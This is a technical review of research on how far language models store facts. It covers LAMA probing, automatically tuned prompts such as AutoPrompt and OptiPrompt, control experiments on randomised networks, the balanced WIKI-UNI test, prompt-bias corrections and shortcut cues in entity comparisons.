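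Part of the advantage of the indirect text may come from practice in reasoning rather than from a better way of storing facts. To learn the capital from this text, a model has to connect the capital's colour with one of several cities, which is good practice for multiple-choice and two-step questions.

A further experiment suggests that practice in reasoning does not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of text. The researchers trained the 8B model on the outright statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier state, and trained it again on the same statements. Its score rose from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on questions that combine two facts. The text was the same both times, so the model had no extra practice in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that word associations in the upper layers had made the training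 text easy to predict, so the first round of training did little to make the lower layers learn the facts. But the gain closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap in scores between the two kinds of text.

### Sorting answers by how the model reached them

Saynova and colleagues took a different approach and left the training text alone. They sorted a model's existing answers into four groups with three questions:

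1. Does the model complete the sentence with something of the right type, such as a place for a birthplace? If it continues with ordinary text instead, the case is generic language modelling.
2. Is the answer among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the prompt? If not, it is guesswork.
3. Could the name or the wording have suggested the answer, and is the model unlikely to have memorised the fact? If so, the answer rests on a heuristic. If neither cue is present, the subject is well known and the answer is correct, it counts as exact fact recall.

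Saynova and colleagues collected 1,322 examples of exact recall for GPT-2 XL, covering only 191 different facts because each fact appears in several wordings. For Llama 2 13B, they collected 5,995 examples covering 601 facts. They used strict criteria to get clean examples of each kind, so these numbers don't measure what share of a model's answers are recalled.

The groups differ in which part of the prompt the answer depends on. Saynova and colleagues blocked GPT-2 XL's last position, where the model produces its answer, from drawing information from the subject's name. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 80% for recalled facts, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. Blocking the rest of the prompt instead lowered it by 15–45% for recalled facts and about 50% for guesses and ordinary text. Blocking the name had little effect on answers about invented people. This is odd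 if the names suggested many of those answers, though the prompt's wording suggested others.

Mixing the groups conceals these differences. The researchers combined recalled facts, heuristic answers and guesses in roughly equal numbers and traced which internal states mattered most. The average looked much like the result for recalled facts alone, although two-thirds of the examples were heuristic answers or guesses. Earlier studies that selected answers only for being correct could easily have mistaken such a mixture for recalled facts.

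However, the sorting checks names and wording but not how often subject and object appear together. If GPT-2 XL completes "Dante was born in ..." with "Florence" only because the two words often appear together, the answer is still correct, stable across wordings and about a famous person, so it will count as exact recall unless the name check removes it. The blocking results fit this possibility too, since a mere association between two words would also produce an answer that depends heavily on the subject and less on the rest of the prompt. Adding templates for other relations, as Elazar and colleagues did, would help to distinguish recall from word association.

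### Comparing rivers, cities and mountains

Comparison questions are another way to separate facts from associations, because the training text rarely contains the comparison. A model that knows the lengths of the Danube and the Rhine can work out which is longer, but it can instead pick the more famous river or the one mentioned first.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models to compare pairs of items on ten attributes, including river length, city population and mountain height. They also asked each model for the numbers themselves. Comparing a model's own numbers was generally more accurate than asking it to compare the items directly, so the models often had the information but did not use it.

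To measure the shortcuts, the researchers selected questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then computed a risk ratio for each cue:

RR = P(correct | the cue favours the right answer) / P(correct | the cue favours the wrong answer)

A cue that makes no difference has a ratio of 1. Of the three cues, order of mention had the largest effect in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, so the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it tended to choose. Popularity, measured by page views, had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25. Co-occurrence was the weakest cue, at about 1.05 to 1.15. Lehmann and colleagues measured co-occurrence differently from Kang and Choi. They used word vectors to estimate how closely a name is associated with words such as "longest" as opposed to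 "shortest", rather than counting pairs in the training text.

For the smallest models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, a simple formula based on the three cues predicted the choices better than the models' numerical estimates did. The estimates became more predictive as models grew. Models with 32 billion parameters were more likely to follow their estimates when these were reliable, but models with 7 or 8 billion were not. The larger models followed their estimates mostly when the two values were far enough apart for even a rough estimate to give the right order, and relied on the cues when their estimates were poor. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that large models do better because they are better at selecting when to use their stored knowledge, not because they have more of it.

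The second half of this conclusion is less secure. Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate rankings by number than some much larger models. But when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the correct value, which favors models that give long replies. They also dropped questions for which a model gave no usable answer, which removed 11.4% of the questions for Llama 3 8B and almost none for most other models. Llama 3 8B's numbers may therefore look better partly because the hardest questions are missing.

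*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied when these shortcuts arise. The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch and used regression to find what best predicted the answers at each stage. At first the models chose whichever name they had seen more often, and then whichever stood in a certain position. They learned to choose the correct answer only if at least 0.1% of the training text consisted of worked comparisons. When the researchers selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the preference for frequent names became much weaker. This is direct evidence that word frequencies in the text cause this preference, though the selection also changed what the text was about.

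The same order appeared in OLMo-2, a family of larger models trained on ordinary text. When asked to compare the areas of countries, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never progressed beyond choosing by position, while those with 13 and 32 billion did. The earliest available checkpoint of the 32B model chose by frequency in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine where the correct answer is the smaller item. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those nine tasks, so partial knowledge of the right answers can't explain the preference.

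Letting a model reason in writing before it answers reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. When Lehmann and colleagues did this with three Qwen3 models, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, and agreement between the answers and the models' own numbers rose by a similar amount. But in many of the traces they read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

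## Tuned prompts that find "facts" in an untrained network

If a model stores facts that a hand-written prompt fails to retrieve, a better prompt should raise its score. Between 2019 and 2021, three research groups searched for better prompts automatically, using example facts to decide which prompts worked. BERT-base's score on LAMA's T-REx questions rose from 31.1% to 48.6% without any change to BERT. The increase could mean that BERT already stored the additional facts.

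Zhong and colleagues, who found the highest-scoring of these prompts, tested this conclusion by running the same search on a network with random parameters, which cannot hold facts. The search still produced many right answers. BERT probably holds somewhat more facts than the hand-written prompts revealed, but a system could also get most of the additional answers right by learning from the examples.

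### Three ways to search for a prompt

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, took subject-object pairs from Wikidata, found Wikipedia sentences that contain both, and turned the words linking them into templates. They also reworded templates by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they kept the template that gave BERT the most correct answers on a separate set of facts. Their prompts, called LPAQA, raised BERT-base's score to 34.1% with one prompt per relation and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of several.

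Some of LAMA's own templates were clearly poor. The citizenship template, as in "Jens Evensen is ... citizen", needs an adjective such as "Danish", but the correct answer in LAMA is the name of a country. BERT-base gets none of the 966 citizenship questions right with this template, but 41.5% right with LPAQA's "is a citizen of".

However, Jiang and colleagues noticed that a few answers dominate some relations, so they also computed accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results. This way, a common answer counts no more than a rare one. By this measure, the single prompts that raised the ordinary score to 34.1% scored 22.8%, the same as the hand-written ones. The weighted combination reached 26.6%.

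*AutoPrompt* drops the requirement that a prompt be a sentence. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, placed five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the gap and replaced them one at a time. To find good replacements, the program estimates how much each token w in the vocabulary would raise the log-probability of the right answers:

estimated gain from w = e(w) · ∇ log P(right answer | prompt)

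Here e(w) is the model's vector for w, and the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the vector of the token to be replaced. The program tries the most promising candidates and keeps the best one. For citizenship, the resulting prompt was the subject's name followed by "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing". The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them from the LAMA test set. In Zhong and colleagues' evaluation, BERT-base scored 42.2% with these prompts. Shin and colleagues concluded that "BERT contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

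Zhong and colleagues went a step further with OptiPrompt, which does not use tokens at all. It adjusts a handful of vectors, each with 768 numbers, the same size as BERT-base's own word vectors. For each relation r, it looks for the vectors that minimise

L_r = −(1/|D_r|) × Σ log P(o | t_r(s))

The sum runs over the pairs of subject s and object o in the example facts D_r, and t_r(s) is the prompt with the subject filled in. The loss is low when BERT assigns high probability to the right answers on average. BERT's parameters stay fixed. The best version, which starts from the word vectors of the hand-written prompt, scored 48.6%.

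| Prompts for BERT-base | One-to-one (capitals) | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | All 41 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA, one prompt per relation | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% |

The tuned prompts did worse than the hand-written ones on capitals. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for capitals and that an automatic search has trouble finding them. But the capital relations are also the ones where almost every question has a different answer, so a prompt can gain nothing by favouring a common answer.

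### What the example facts give away

All three groups made sure that no test fact was among the examples. Learning that Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born, but the examples can still reveal which answers are likely, because they come from similar sources to the test questions and many of the same answers dominate both.

To find out how much this matters, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple classifiers that don't use a language model to the example facts. The first always gives the relation's most common answer among the examples, and it scores 17.3% on LAMA. (The 22.0% baseline from the original LAMA paper is higher because it uses the most common answer in the test questions.) This classifier does well on a few relations where one answer is far more common than the rest. For example, Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the questions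 about continents.

The second is a Naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words w₁, w₂, ... in the subject's name. It picks the object o with the highest value of

P(o | r) × P(w₁ | o) × P(w₂ | o) × ...

The first factor is how common the answer is for the relation, and the others are how often each word occurs in the names of subjects with that answer. This classifier scores 24.6% overall, only 6.5 points below BERT-base with hand-written prompts. On "manufacturer" it scores 62.0%, compared with 8.9% for a classifier that always gives the most common answer, because it learns that Chevrolet makes things with "Chevrolet" in their names. On capitals, both classifiers score close to zero.

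### Tuning prompts on a network that has learned nothing

The classifiers show that the examples contain useful patterns, but a prompt might be too limited to pick them up. Zhong and colleagues therefore tuned prompts on two altered copies of BERT-base, one with only its word vectors randomized and the other with all its parameters randomized.

A network whose parameters are all random contains nothing that BERT learned from its training text. The prompt still includes the subject's name, but the name is useless without some link between names and answers. Only the tuned vectors could supply such a link, or a preference for a common answer, and the search tuned them using only the example facts. Any success beyond chance must therefore come from those examples.

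The researchers also fine-tuned both altered networks, training all their parameters on the examples, to estimate how much a more flexible system could learn from the same data. The table gives their results averaged over the 41 relations.

| Method | Random word vectors | All parameters random |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 25.8% | 21.0% |

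OptiPrompt gets about a sixth of the questions right with an untrained network. Nearly all of these correct answers are the most common answer for their relation. The tuned vectors apparently push the network towards that answer, such as "French" or "Antarctica", whatever the subject is. When only the word vectors were randomised, the prompts also learned cues from names. They scored 45.8% on "member of", where always giving the most common answer among the examples would score only 2.2%.

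Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the inner layers of small models random and trained only the vectors at the input and output. The models learned to add ten-digit numbers without error, but they memorised only 4.5% of a large set of arbitrary pairs, compared with 80.5% for fully trained models. OptiPrompt adjusts far fewer parameters, but favouring one answer per relation requires much less learning.

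AutoPrompt's prompts do learn something from the examples, despite its 0.0% score. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produce the most common answer among the examples more than 95% of the time, such as "jazz" for genre, "politician" for occupation and "IBM" for employer. The prompt for the position someone holds, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", produces "bishop" for every subject in the test. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by keeping proper nouns and correct answers out of the prompts, but they acknowledged that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

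Even adding one word can have this effect. With LAMA's template for the same relation, "has the position of ...", BERT-base answers "bishop" 9.5% of the time. With LPAQA's version, which adds "a" before the gap, it answers "bishop" 50.9% of the time. "Bishop" is the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

So tests on a random network probably understate how much prompts learn from the examples when the network is trained. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this, since its probes learned arbitrary labels for words much less well from a random network than from a trained one.

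Zhong and colleagues adapted their controls from research on whether models represent grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) gives words random labels and checks whether a classifier can learn those too. If it can, its success on real labels is weak evidence about the model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike real tasks because the best way to solve them is pure memorisation. Zhong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by randomising the network and keeping the real answers, which preserves the patterns in the facts. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes control tasks as a baseline for classifiers that read a model's activations.

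A related control for newer models substitutes another model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For two of the three, classifiers that used another model's activations did about as well on factual questions. This is partly because two models are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions. Where they differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. A classifier can therefore be accurate mostly by detecting which questions are easy for any model.

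### Easy and hard facts

To estimate how much of the improvement came from the examples, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if the Naive Bayes classifier or either of the two fine-tuned random networks, all fitted to the examples, got it right. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
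| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Averaged over relations, AutoPrompt scores 26.7 percentage points higher than the hand-written prompts on the easy facts and 2.4 points higher on the hard ones. OptiPrompt scores 34.1 points higher on the easy facts and 8.7 points higher on the hard ones. Easy facts make up only 31% of the test, but they account for 81% of the roughly 4,100 right answers that AutoPrompt adds and 68% of the roughly 6,200 that OptiPrompt adds.

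The questions about which position an athlete plays are an extreme case. AutoPrompt answers all 397 easy ones correctly and none of the 555 hard ones, because its prompt nearly always produces "midfielder". This raises the score from 0.5% to 41.7% without using any information about individual players. Shin and colleagues had cited this relation as one where their method does especially well, because the hand-written prompt is not specific enough.

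About two-fifths of AutoPrompt's small gain on hard facts comes from one relation, citizenship, where the hand-written template scored zero. Without that relation, the gain is only about 1.4 points. AutoPrompt gets 43.1% of the hard citizenship questions right, and LPAQA gets 31.9% with a plain grammatical sentence. The citizenship result is good evidence that bad wording can hide what a model is able to answer, but showing this didn't require an elaborate search.

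OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is the best evidence in these experiments that BERT stores more facts than the hand-written prompts retrieved. Two of the hard facts are about where a politician worked. For Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian, BERT predicts "London" with the hand-written prompt, "Copenhagen" with AutoPrompt's and "Oslo", the correct answer, with OptiPrompt's. For William Lyon Mackenzie King, a Canadian prime minister, the predictions, in the same order, are "Canada", "Montreal" and "Ottawa". BERT may have stored these facts, but in the first case it could also have predicted the capital from a Scandinavian name.

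Zhong and colleagues point out that a hard fact may still be guessable, because their three systems may have missed some patterns in the examples. Easy facts may also be stored in BERT. Hand-written prompts still bring out 41.5% of them without any tuning. BERT gives Dutch as the native language of the designer Jan van Krimpen with every kind of prompt, and the Naive Bayes classifier gives the same answer. The fact counts as easy because the classifier got it right, but none of the controls can show how BERT arrived at an individual answer.

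Tuning can raise the score by reducing M (stored facts that the model fails to produce) or by increasing F (right answers the model gives without having stored the fact). The split suggests that AutoPrompt's gain probably came more from increasing F. This is less clear for OptiPrompt, since some of its additional easy answers may be facts that BERT had stored.

Random networks can also help in comparing models. On a reduced test set, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% with BERT-large and 50.8% with BERT-base. With random parameters, BERT-large scored slightly lower than BERT-base, at 19.3% against 19.9%. So BERT-large's lead does not seem to come from a greater ability to learn from the examples, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger model may store 1 or 2% more of the facts.

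### Subtracting the prompt's own preference

In *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured which answer a prompt favours when it names no subject. They replaced the subject with a placeholder and recorded the answer that BERT-base ranked highest. Giving that answer to every question about the prompt's relation scores 5.2% on LAMA for the hand-written prompts, 13.5% for AutoPrompt's and 16.5% for OptiPrompt's.

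They then tried to remove the preference. If V(T, x) is the vector that BERT computes at the gap for template T and subject x, and V(T, –) is the vector it computes with the placeholder, the corrected vector is

V′ = V(T, x) − V(T, –)

Xu and colleagues restricted BERT's answers to V′, the set of answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace. This makes the scores below higher than the earlier ones.

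| Prompts | BERT-base, before → after | BERT-large, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1% → 32.4% | 38.7% → 32.2% |
| LPAQA | 38.1% → 31.0% | 40.2% → 31.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9% → 33.4% | 43.5% → 34.8% |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7% → 34.1% | 52.4% → 38.6% |

The correction cuts OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts from 12.6 points to 1.7 with BERT-base. A lead of 6.4 points remains with BERT-large, so the preference for certain answers doesn't explain all of OptiPrompt's advantage. The correction also lowers the probability of common answers even where those answers are justified, so the corrected scores are an imperfect measure of stored facts.

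Another approach is to balance the examples before tuning. In *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) reduced the two most common answers in each relation to the frequency of the third. With BERT-base, the score of P-tuning, a method similar to OptiPrompt, fell only from 49.4% to 48.8%, while another method's score fell from 47.5% to 42.3%. If these methods did well only because one or two answers dominate the examples, P-tuning's score should have fallen much more. But the balanced examples still contain cues from names, and some answers are still more common than others.

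One can also balance the test, as *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) does with a set of questions described in the next section. The paper argues that "better" prompts are mainly those whose biases match LAMA's answers.

For newer models, the prompts tuned on BERT have no advantage. Llama 2 7B scored 51.9% with the hand-written prompts and 49.2% with LPAQA's, and after the correction the two were almost equal. Better ways of asking can still bring out more facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) looks at models trained to reason in writing before they answer. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not supply directly, and less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Such reasoning requires no search over example facts, so this result supports the original lower-bound argument without the problem that affects tuned prompts.

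### Word vectors as a cheap baseline

The controls so far estimate what a prompt can learn from example facts. In *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) asked how well a much simpler system does when it learns from ordinary text, with no example facts. They used fastText, a program that gives each word a single fixed vector and gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Training it on Wikipedia took about 0.3% of the energy needed to train BERT.

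For each question, the system takes the vector a of the subject and picks the candidate whose vector b has the highest cosine similarity to it:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The candidates are all the objects that appear as correct answers for the relation. The system gets no other information about the relation. If two relations had the same list of candidate cities, it would have to give the same answer for Dante's place of birth and his place of death.

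The fastText system scored 41.2% on LAMA, while BERT-base scored 39.6% with hand-written prompts and the same candidates. On LAMA-UHN, the version without the most helpful names, fastText scored 33.4% and BERT 30.7%. When the researchers removed all questions with the most common answer, fastText rose to 42.5% and BERT fell to 35.7%, so fastText was not relying on the most common answers.

The comparison favours fastText in two ways. The list of candidates supplies the answer type, which BERT can usually infer from the prompt. FastText also had a vocabulary of a million tokens, against BERT's 30,000. With BERT's vocabulary, fastText scored only 26.9%, because it has to average the vectors for the pieces of a name, while BERT can combine them more effectively.

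Unlike the Naive Bayes classifier, fastText has learned something about individual subjects from its training text. It correctly gives Toyota as the owner of Lexus, where BERT gives "Chrysler". But it also gives Nintendo as the owner of the Xbox and Ukraine as a country bordering Ukraine. These mistakes are typical of a system that has learned which things are associated but not how they are related.

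Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may answer LAMA's questions in much the same way, by finding the candidate most similar to the subject. Equal scores are weak evidence for this, since the two systems often get different questions right. For instance, BERT correctly names Microsoft as the owner of the Xbox. The baseline does show that a system given the type of answer can match BERT's score on LAMA without any information about the relation in the question.

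## A test set in which every answer is equally common

Tuned prompts raised BERT's score on LAMA partly by favouring answers that are common in the test. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, by Boxi Cao, Hongyu Lin and colleagues, removes that advantage with WIKI-UNI, a test in which every answer is equally common. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. The researchers conclude that earlier scores reflected how well a prompt fits the answers in the test rather than how well it retrieves facts from the model.

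Their results are good evidence that guessing common answers raises a model's score on LAMA, but weaker evidence that BERT's right answers are mostly guesses. The 14-point fall probably overstates the effect of guessing, because the new questions are also likely to be harder.

### How WIKI-UNI evens out the answers

Suppose a test asks where 100 people were born, and 40 of them were born in Paris. A program that always answers "Paris" scores 40%. If the 100 people were instead born in 50 cities, two in each, the same program scores 2%.

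WIKI-UNI applies this idea to LAMA's 41 relations. For each relation, Cao and colleagues drew 50,000 random Wikidata facts whose object is a single token, and dropped those whose object is not in the model's vocabulary. They then counted the facts for each object, deleted the objects whose count was below the median, and kept exactly the median number of facts for each of the others. Within a relation, every remaining object is therefore the right answer equally often. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

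### Different answers, similar predictions

| BERT-large, average per relation | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that share the commonest right answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions that share the five commonest right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Predictions that consist of BERT's commonest answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Predictions that consist of BERT's five commonest answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
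| Precision at 1 | 30.36% | 16.47% |

BERT repeats answers almost as often on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA, although the correct answers in WIKI-UNI are far more varied. BERT gives its five most common answers to 52.2% of the WIKI-UNI questions, but no five answers are correct for more than 7.8% of them. This repetition alone therefore makes at least 44.4% of its predictions wrong. For LAMA, the same subtraction gives a minimum of only 9.9%.

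Cao and colleagues also correlated how often BERT gives each answer on LAMA with how often it gives that answer on WIKI-UNI. The correlation exceeds 0.8 in more than half of the relations, whether the prompts are LAMA's hand-written ones, LPAQA's or AutoPrompt's. For birthplaces, the distribution of BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI is closer to that of LAMA's correct answers than to that of WIKI-UNI's. RoBERTa-large shows the same pattern, with correlations above 0.9 in most relations, and its precision falls from 23.65% on LAMA to 13.59% on WIKI-UNI.

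A model that answered every question correctly would give each answer equally often on WIKI-UNI. BERT's predictions are uneven, so it clearly falls back on a few common words. But about 84% of its answers on WIKI-UNI are wrong, and these errors largely determine the overall pattern of its predictions. If BERT had stored the facts behind all its correct answers and had given common words for the rest, its predictions on the two sets could look just as similar.

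Repeating common answers can't explain the 16.47% of WIKI-UNI questions that BERT still gets right, since giving the same answer every time scores only 1.7%. BERT may guess some of them from the subject's name, because WIKI-UNI does not filter out questions like "Fiat Multipla is produced by ...", where the name contains the answer.

### Asking without a subject

To find out where the repeated answers come from, Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the object, so that BERT received only "... was born in ...". They call its probabilities for the missing object the prompt-only distribution. In more than half of the relations, this distribution has a correlation above 0.6 with BERT's predictions on WIKI-UNI. They describe BERT's method as "guided guessing", in which the prompt mostly determines the answer and the subject has a moderate influence. The correlation is lower in some relations,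 mainly because the subject there affects which type of answer fits.

These correlations compare totals over many questions, and the prompt seems to matter less for single questions. Wang and colleagues compared how highly BERT ranks the right answer with and without the subject. The two ranks correlate at only 0.26 for hand-written prompts and at 0.37 to 0.43 for tuned ones. Newman and colleagues, who reused WIKI-UNI in a test described in a later section, also reply that the subject does affect the top answer.

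Saynova and colleagues applied a version of the prompt-only test to individual answers. They replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and flagged an answer if it was among the model's ten most likely words for the resulting sentence. Of the 1,209 supposedly recalled answers from GPT-2 XL, 335 were flagged only by this test, 155 only by the test for names, and 20 by both. So the prompt's wording could explain about twice as many answers as names could. However, ten words is a generous limit. If "London" is among them, the test flags every correct "London", even if the model had stored the fact.

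### Do better prompts only fit the answers better?

To measure how well a prompt's own preferences match LAMA's answers, Cao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If P(o) is the share of questions whose right answer is o, and Q(o) is the probability of o in the prompt-only distribution, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_o P(o) × log(P(o) / Q(o))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. If two cities are each the right answer half of the time, but the prompt gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). It has no upper limit and becomes very large if the prompt gives almost no probability to words that are often right.

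| Prompts for BERT-large | Precision on LAMA | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.36% | 12.27 |
| LPAQA | 39.49% | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36% | 10.27 |

The better a set of prompts fits the answers, the higher it scores. For the relation describing where someone worked, the hand-written prompt "used to work in" scores 11.01% and has a divergence of 19.07. The prompt "was born in" expresses a different relation but scores 40.25%, and its divergence of 2.21 indicates a closer fit. For citizenship, "returned to" scores 43.58%, while LAMA's faulty "is ... citizen" scores zero.

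Three sets of prompts are not much evidence for a general rule, and prompts can also fit poorly because they favour words of the wrong type. Divergences above 10 suggest that this is happening, since a strong preference for one city over another produced a divergence of only 0.51 in the example above. "Used to work in" could just as well be followed by "television" as by a city. A prompt that reliably produces cities would fit better and score higher even if BERT had stored everyone's place of work.

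Another experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that this explains two of their three examples. They put ten solved examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each question and made sure none contained the right answer. For places of work, the share of predictions that were cities rose by 71 percentage points and precision rose by 26, to about 37%, which closed most of the gap between the two prompts without any change to the hand-written one. For citizenship, precision rose from zero to 43.4%, almost exactly the score of "returned to".

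Their third example supports their argument better. For the relation "instance of", replacing "is a" with "is a small" raises precision from 30.15% to 52.60%. Solved examples add only two points, so the type of answer was not the main problem.

Across all relations, the solved examples raised precision from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among words of the right type, the correct answer ranked higher for 33% of the questions and lower for 31%. The examples helped BERT give a city when the question called for one, but didn't help it choose the right city.

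WIKI-UNI tests more directly whether better prompts retrieve more facts, because every prompt is tested on the same questions and gains little from favouring common answers. Xu and colleagues ran this test on BERT-base, restricting the model to answers of the right type. AutoPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts shrinks from 6.8 points on LAMA to 0.6 on WIKI-UNI, OptiPrompt's shrinks from 12.6 to 3.1, and LPAQA's one-point lead disappears. So the argument seems right about AutoPrompt and LPAQA, but OptiPrompt keeps a small advantage that common answers can't explain.

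### Subtracting the prompt's preference on a balanced test

Xu and colleagues measure a prompt's preference by comparing the prompt-only distribution Q with a uniform distribution U, in which every candidate is equally likely. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and, unlike the KL divergence, has an upper limit:

JS(Q, U) = ½ KL(Q‖A) + ½ KL(U‖A), where A = (Q + U) / 2

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts bias BERT toward particular answers more strongly than hand-written prompts and LPAQA's do. But hand-written prompts can also bias it heavily. Given "is affiliated with the ... religion" without a subject, BERT-base assigns "Christian" a probability of up to 90%.

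Treating a uniform distribution as the ideal seems too strict. Someone who knew nothing about a person would not consider every religion equally likely, so favoring some answers over others is reasonable. This becomes a problem when it outweighs information about the subject.

The correction described in the previous section does lower scores on LAMA but raise them on WIKI-UNI, where BERT-base gains 2.6 to 4.6 points, depending on the prompts. The correction changes BERT's answer for the religion of Albanians from "Christian" to "Muslim", for the position of the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak from "midfielder" to "goaltender", and for the developer of iChat from "Intel" to "Apple".

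These gains suggest that the prompt's preference concealed information BERT had about the subjects. The same preference can therefore increase F on LAMA by producing lucky guesses and increase M on WIKI-UNI by hiding facts. However, the correction can't distinguish a stored fact from a cue in the subject's name.

Xu and colleagues also removed the questions whose answers were among the 32 words that each prompt favours most. On the remaining LAMA questions, the correction raised scores by up to 10.8 points instead of lowering them. The filter makes such a gain easier to achieve, because the correction steers BERT away from the favoured words, which are never right after this filter.

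Such corrections also need a new estimate each time. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects newer models' preferences on questions with a fixed set of answers, found that estimates do not carry over reliably between models, datasets or prompts.

### Common answers may also be easier

If w_o is the share of questions with answer o, and a_o is the model's accuracy on those questions, then

score = Σ_o w_o × a_o

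WIKI-UNI makes all the weights w_o within a relation equal, which lowers the score of any model that is more accurate on common answers. BERT may do well on people born in Paris because it predicts "Paris" too readily, or because its training text contained more about Paris and the people born there. Equal weights lower its score in either case. Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT-large is more accurate on objects that its training text mentions often.

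WIKI-UNI also uses different subjects from LAMA. Newman and colleagues note that LAMA's facts come with references to where Wikipedia states them, and BERT learned from Wikipedia. WIKI-UNI's facts were sampled at random from Wikidata, so BERT may never have read some of them. In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) criticise random sampling for including too many obscure entries, such as Umber Island near Antarctica. They also point out that seven of the 41 relations contain over half of WIKI-UNI's questions, though this matters little for scores averaged over relations.

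The corrected scores show roughly how much of the fall comes from lost guesses. If lost guesses explained the whole fall, removing the prompt's preference should almost close the gap between the two tests. The table uses scores from Xu and colleagues.

| Model and prompts | LAMA | WIKI-UNI | Gap in points | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hand-written | 37.1% | 20.0% | 17.1 | 8.2 |
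| BERT-base, OptiPrompt | 49.7% | 23.1% | 26.6 | 8.4 |
| BERT-large, hand-written | 38.7% | 22.6% | 16.1 | 6.1 |
| BERT-large, OptiPrompt | 52.4% | 24.8% | 27.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, hand-written | 51.9% | 27.5% | 24.4 | 16.5 |

The correction closes between half and two-thirds of the gap for BERT, but only a third for Llama 2. The rest of the gap is consistent with the questions being harder, especially for Llama 2. These fractions are rough estimates, because the correction is imperfect and may leave some guesses in place.

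How often a subject and object appear together in the training text can make a large difference to accuracy, even when every answer is equally common in the test. Wiland and colleagues built BEAR, a test of 7,731 questions on 60 relations, with equally common answers but better-known subjects and objects. It inserts each candidate answer into a sentence and takes the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. In *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), Christoph, Ploner and colleagues trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted how many of its sentences mention both the subject and the object of each BEAR fact. The models correctly answered 26–33% of the questions about facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79–89% of those about facts with more.

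They also fitted a curve for the probability of a right answer after x sentences:

p(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns. For the best model it is 0.120, which gives a predicted accuracy of 12% for a fact with no such sentences, 34% for one with ten and 62% for one with a thousand. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds a similar relationship in 38 models, including closed ones. Their recall of scholarly references improves with model size and with how well the training data cover the topic.

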